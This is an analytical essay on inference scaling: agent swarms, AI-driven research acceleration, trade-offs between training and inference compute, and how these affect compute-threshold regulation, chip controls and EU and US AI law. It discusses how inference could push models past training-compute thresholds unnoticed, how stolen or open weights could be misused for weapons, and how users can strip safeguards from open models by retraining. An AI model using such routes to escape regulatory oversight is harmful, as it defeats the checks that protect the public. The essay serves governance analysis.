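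Ord estimates that the leading companies may already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that could serve GPT-4 to customers, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware. A company could divide this compute unevenly, using 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks and the normal amount on everything else.

People disagree about how much a model gains from such treatment. In an online debate after GPT-5's release, one side argued that evaluators consistently underestimate how much more a model can do, and that even an hour spent learning to write better prompts still improves results a lot. Agents that run simulated businesses also make blunders that the same models rarely make when programming, where developers have put far more work into the surrounding tools. The other side replied that RL had already brought out most of the easily reached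 ability. Claude Opus 4, for instance, scored 67% on a software benchmark with little more than a command line, not far below the 74% it reached otherwise. One participant on this side guessed that huge amounts of inference, costing as much as human wages or far more, might show what models would be able to do 6 to 12 months later.

That guess may be low. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs thirty times the normal budget today, roughly the gap between 3% of human cost and parity, will fit the normal budget in one and a half to two years. But existing models often stop improving before they have spent thirty times as much, which favours the lower figure. A jump of six months to two years of progress would be abrupt if it happened in a few weeks, but nobody could repeat it until new models or methods had created more room for it.

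### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The debate about headroom predates the large agent teams of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's September article *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent running continuously.

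This case is hard to reconcile with the view that inference scaling makes powerful AI rare and slow. The solution took a great deal of inference, but OpenAI had enough chips to finish in under four days. Running thousands of copies on one problem is a form of inference scaling, so the workforce in the deployment overhang argument can be the same thing as the large compute budget for a single answer.

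The case is less clear as evidence about how much chips and ideas each contribute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, an important idea came from people, and the agents carried it out.

Ord's autumn essay "Swarm Scaling" estimates how much extra agents help. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a team of four needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to do equally well. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four ran in parallel, the job could in theory take half the time. Ord finds that multiplying the number of agents by n helps about as much as giving one agent n^λ times the tokens. Ten times the agents are worth 3 to 5 times the tokens, so λ is between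 about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use a similar exponent for human researchers, who also duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models another reason for the shortfall. In its simulations, a task is a network of steps, and each step can start only after the steps it depends on are complete. Whenever an agent runs out of work, a coordinator starts a new agent on any step that is ready. No number of agents can finish the task sooner than the longest chain of dependent steps allows.

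If Ord's exponent held up to 10,000 agents, the team would match a single agent using about 80 to 600 times the tokens of one member. OpenAI's 88 hours would then correspond to between ten months and six years of work by a single agent. This estimate is shaky, because results from a team of four are weak evidence about a team of thousands. A single agent also might not manage such a long run. In a later comment, Ord points out that models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, the agent has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, which probably makes further thinking less productive. Large teams may then become competitive on total tokens as well as on time, although their members also have to rely on summaries of one another's work.

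These diminishing returns contradict the third premise of the deployment overhang, at least for joint work. With λ at 0.5, a million copies working on one problem are worth a thousand times the tokens of one copy. But the same exponent also reduces the loss from inference scaling. If each copy needs 100 times the compute, the chips can run 10,000 copies instead of a million, and their joint effort falls from 1,000 to 100, a factor of ten instead of a hundred. When the copies do separate jobs, such as answering different customers, the full hundredfold loss remains.

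Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large teams of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. Results in mathematics may well overstate what such teams can do elsewhere, because extra inference helps most when answers can be checked reliably, and a computer can check a proof. Clark expects the returns to improve as developers learn how to get agents to cooperate. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large teams, arguing that people cannot keep track of more than about ten agents.

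### Chips that produce algorithms

AI research is the job for which the size of this workforce matters most. If agents find a way to run a model with half the compute, the same chips can immediately run twice as many copies, and some of those copies can look for the next improvement. Agents running on the hardware then produce the ideas that were supposed to be the other bottleneck. Even an expensive model could be worth running if it found a much cheaper successor. Ord had hoped that λ would be low enough to make such a runaway loop less likely, but concluded that it was not.

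There is now some evidence that the loop has started. METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, draws on the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that revealing it could help other developers move faster.

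A doubled pace is still far from an explosion. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be faster than progress on research as a whole, which includes choosing what to work on and interpreting messy results. And research agents need chips that could otherwise run experiments, so adding more agents eventually slows the experiments they depend on. But if the cost of a given ability also began to fall twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the yearly fall would go from 5–10-fold to 25–100-fold, and a hundredfold handicap would last 12 to 17 months instead of two to three years.

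## Does capability still depend on training compute, and what follows for regulation?

Regulators have used the size of a training run as a rough guide to what a model can do. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). If a developer can get the same ability from a smaller model by using more compute each time it runs, the threshold no longer separates the strongest models from the rest. How serious this is depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace, and on when more inference stops helping.

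### The exchange rate

The cleanest measurement of how training compute trades against search comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones used AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones then varied how much each network could search before it moved. On a 9-by-9 board, a player with ten times the training compute needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. Jones had expected search to be a much more efficient use of compute than training, and was surprised that the two traded so evenly. Jones suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

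The usual reference for language models is a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI. Their estimates, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces, depend on how easily someone can check an answer. Repeated attempts can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute with about 28 times the inference compute when answers are hard to check, and for a thousandfold cut with a million times the inference compute when they are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests.

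Ord's summary of both studies is that 100 times the training compute has roughly the same effect as 1,000 times the inference compute. That is a fair middle value, but neither study measured it. Applying Jones's rate twice gives 225 times the inference compute, and the two Epoch AI rates give about 800 and 10,000 times.

These rates provide a check on Ord's example of how inference could get around a legal threshold. In it, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. If replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 10^a times the inference, then multiplying inference by M has the same effect as multiplying training by M^(1/a).

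| Source of the rate | Inference that replaces 10x training | Training that 10,000x inference replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15x | about 2,500x |
| Epoch AI, expensive checking | 28x | about 570x |
| Ord's summary of both | 32x | about 460x |
| Epoch AI, cheap checking | 100x | 100x |

By Ord's summary, the model would gain a factor of about 460, not 1,000. The example still fits the wider range he gives elsewhere, in which ten times the inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times the training compute. The difference hardly matters for the EU's threshold of 10^25, since even a factor of 100 would take the model well past it.

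The bigger problem is that inference compute may stop substituting for training compute long before it has grown 10,000-fold. Jones's largest search was only 512 times the smallest. In the Epoch AI figures, repeated attempts with expensive checking replace at most a factor of ten in training compute, which would take Ord's model only to the 10^25 level. Combining techniques can extend the range, but Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* still puts it at "often a few orders of magnitude".

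Repeated attempts show why the curves flatten. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This approaches 1 as k grows, but only if p is above zero, and a model that lacks necessary knowledge may never succeed. The attempts are also rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Does inference replace training or depend on it?

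In the most thorough recent test, the UK AI Security Institute gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half the runs they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that it had been saved. The study also used earlier runs of two cybersecurity tests on a partly different set of models.

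The table shows the average gain over the largest budget in common use, combining both kinds of run. The last column divides each gain by the logarithm of the increase in tokens, because the increases vary widely.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
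| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench seems small, but the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores were flat, rising only a third of a point with 625 times as many tokens. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam combine very different results from different models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

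Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The study counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right, so even the lower figure overstates the gain for a user who has no answer key and must pick out the right answer. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and few ran out of tokens.

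Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. The newer models solved harder problems more reliably, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. They also gained less from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts, because they made better use of a single long attempt. This suggests that inference compute complements whatever makes newer models better. But the study did not measure training compute, and newer models also have better algorithms and training data.

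Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at training compute directly by combining published benchmark runs with estimates of how much each model had used. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and returns to extra tokens diminished in every period studied. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ 14-fold, which is close to Jones's rate. The gap in inference compute is probably smaller still, because models with less training are usually smaller and so use less compute per token.

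Models with more training also tend to be newer, so this comparison can't fully separate the effects of training compute and release date either. A better comparison in the same study uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and gained five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark. On the harder tasks, then, extra training increased the gains from extra inference.

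DeepSeek's R1 is the standard example on the other side. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. A strong model can therefore fall below the threshold. But o1 also reasons at length, so R1's result doesn't show that inference compute replaced training compute. Efficient training probably explains much of how R1 performed so well with that much compute.

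Training still limits what inference can do, but only loosely. A model somewhat below a training-compute threshold can perform like one above it, especially on work that a computer can check. There is only weak evidence that extra inference could make up for a thousandfold gap in training compute on most tasks. Cybersecurity is a worrying exception to the flattening of gains from inference, since all ten models in the institute's capture-the-flag hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens.

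### What would change for governance

Ord's view of the consequences has softened. In February 2025, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argued that rapid growth in inference for users would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. The October version, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that it would "potentially undermine" such measures. It adds that regulators need not abandon them, since the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training, and these benefit from inference too. The October version also adds "somewhat" to its claims about stolen and open weights.

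Commercial incentives support the softer version. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving users, and that using ten times as much compute for training would cut the compute needed for inference to a tenth. Moving to 10 units of each reduces the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. A company with many customers therefore has little reason to stay under a training-compute threshold by training a small model and using a huge amount of compute to run it. Someone who cares about only a few tasks has more reason to do so.

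That difference in scale also matters for theft. In Ord's scenario, training stays at about today's level while the inference each task needs grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to run a rival service would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the much larger cost of inference, so the stolen weights would be worth less. But a thief who wanted help with a chemical or biological weapon might need only a handful of answers. If a normal answer costs ten cents, one with 10,000 times the inference costs $1,000, which is too expensive for a million customers but affordable for a single attack. More models then become dangerous if someone is willing to pay for the inference, even though each is less useful to steal for business.

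The same reasoning applies to open weights, which anyone can download. Needing a lot of inference compute makes them less attractive to ordinary users and slows the spread of dangerous abilities to people who need to use them at scale. It offers much less protection against rare, expensive misuse. Any protection also fades as inference gets cheaper.

Inference scaling also makes access less equal. While progress came from pre-training, most users got much the same model. Once better answers cost more to produce, companies can charge more for them, and OpenAI has already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. Higher running costs could also make the business less like software, where a large company can spread a fixed cost over many customers. Ord thinks this might leave more room for smaller companies, though that seems doubtful where they have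 to rent chips from larger ones.

Ord also expects less need for enormous data centres. Training benefits from having all its chips in one place, but a company can answer users' questions from many sites. Governments would then find it harder to track new models by watching the largest sites, and would lose some of the leverage they get from approving the power plants those sites need.

Inference used during training counts towards the EU's threshold, but Ord says the duties apply only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could improve a model a great deal before anyone outside knew, which would make the eventual release more of a shock. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work arguing that the Act also covers AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out in detail what the duties would require.

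### Chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The rules define restricted chips by performance. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they rely on officials being able to detect smuggling through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones. Ord expects inference scaling to weaken such controls, because many more suppliers can provide inference than can host a frontier training run.

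On the other hand, a country that needs a hundred times as much inference for every task needs many more chips to use AI across its economy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Having less compute makes it harder both to train models and to serve users. Chip controls may therefore do more to limit how widely a country can use advanced AI than to stop it from using a lot of inference on a few important problems.

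Arithmetic speed is also a poor measure of how well a chip runs models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule based mainly on arithmetic speed could miss much of that growth.

### The law in December 2026

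The EU AI Act defines its most serious category of model by capability rather than compute. The European Commission explains that a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that the Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Ord points out that the EU's AI Office can also designate a model because of its capabilities. A model below that threshold can therefore fall under the stricter rules, but only if officials notice it.

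Inference compute becomes relevant once a model is in that category. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, risk assessments should take account of the computing resources available at inference. The code also requires signatories to test models with state-of-the-art methods for eliciting their abilities, such as adjusting inference compute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that companies reported some such adjustments, including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and five attempts per question in some weapons-related tests. A determined attacker could make far more than five attempts.

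Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

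In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the same threshold with a revenue test. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, it will require large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

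### Proposed repairs

One fix is to keep the current compute threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. Ord notes that this makes the rules more complicated. It would also cover many more models now that such training is common. Counting users' inference compute toward the threshold has a worse flaw, because the same model could be regulated or not depending on how someone used it.

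A strict cap on training needs a wider margin than a threshold that only triggers paperwork. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under such a cap, inference would be one of the few legal ways left to improve results, so developers would have a strong reason to use more compute for it. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the institute, thinks thresholds remain useful but should allow for the capability that inference can add.

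Testing across a range of inference budgets deals with the problem more directly. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve against compute, and comparing old and new models at the same budgets. Caparelli Piochi would have companies declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to the model, and run dangerous-capability tests at that level. The proposal would also require logs of the model's reasoning for high-risk uses. However, an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, so a limit per call does not limit the total, and no maximum can be enforced on open-weight models. For those models, testers would have to choose a budget a plausible attacker could afford and check whether performance was still rising at that level.

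Such tests could also support capability thresholds, under which a company's duties depend on what its model can do. The EU could adopt these under the current Act, whereas California would have to change SB 53. Capability thresholds are tied directly to the danger, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rules apply, and a test that stops too early will miss abilities. Training compute is still useful as an easy way to decide which models to test first, particularly for an office with 36 evaluators.

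Other proposals attach duties to companies instead of models. A large developer would have to report on its most capable systems even while they were still in-house, which addresses Ord's worry about losing visibility. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already take this approach in part, through their revenue tests. However, revenue tests are poorly suited to catching a small group that runs a downloaded model on rented chips.

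For that case, regulators would have to look at inference itself, for instance by requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. None was adequate against a state with advanced capabilities running its own models, and users can remove an open model's built-in safeguards by retraining it.
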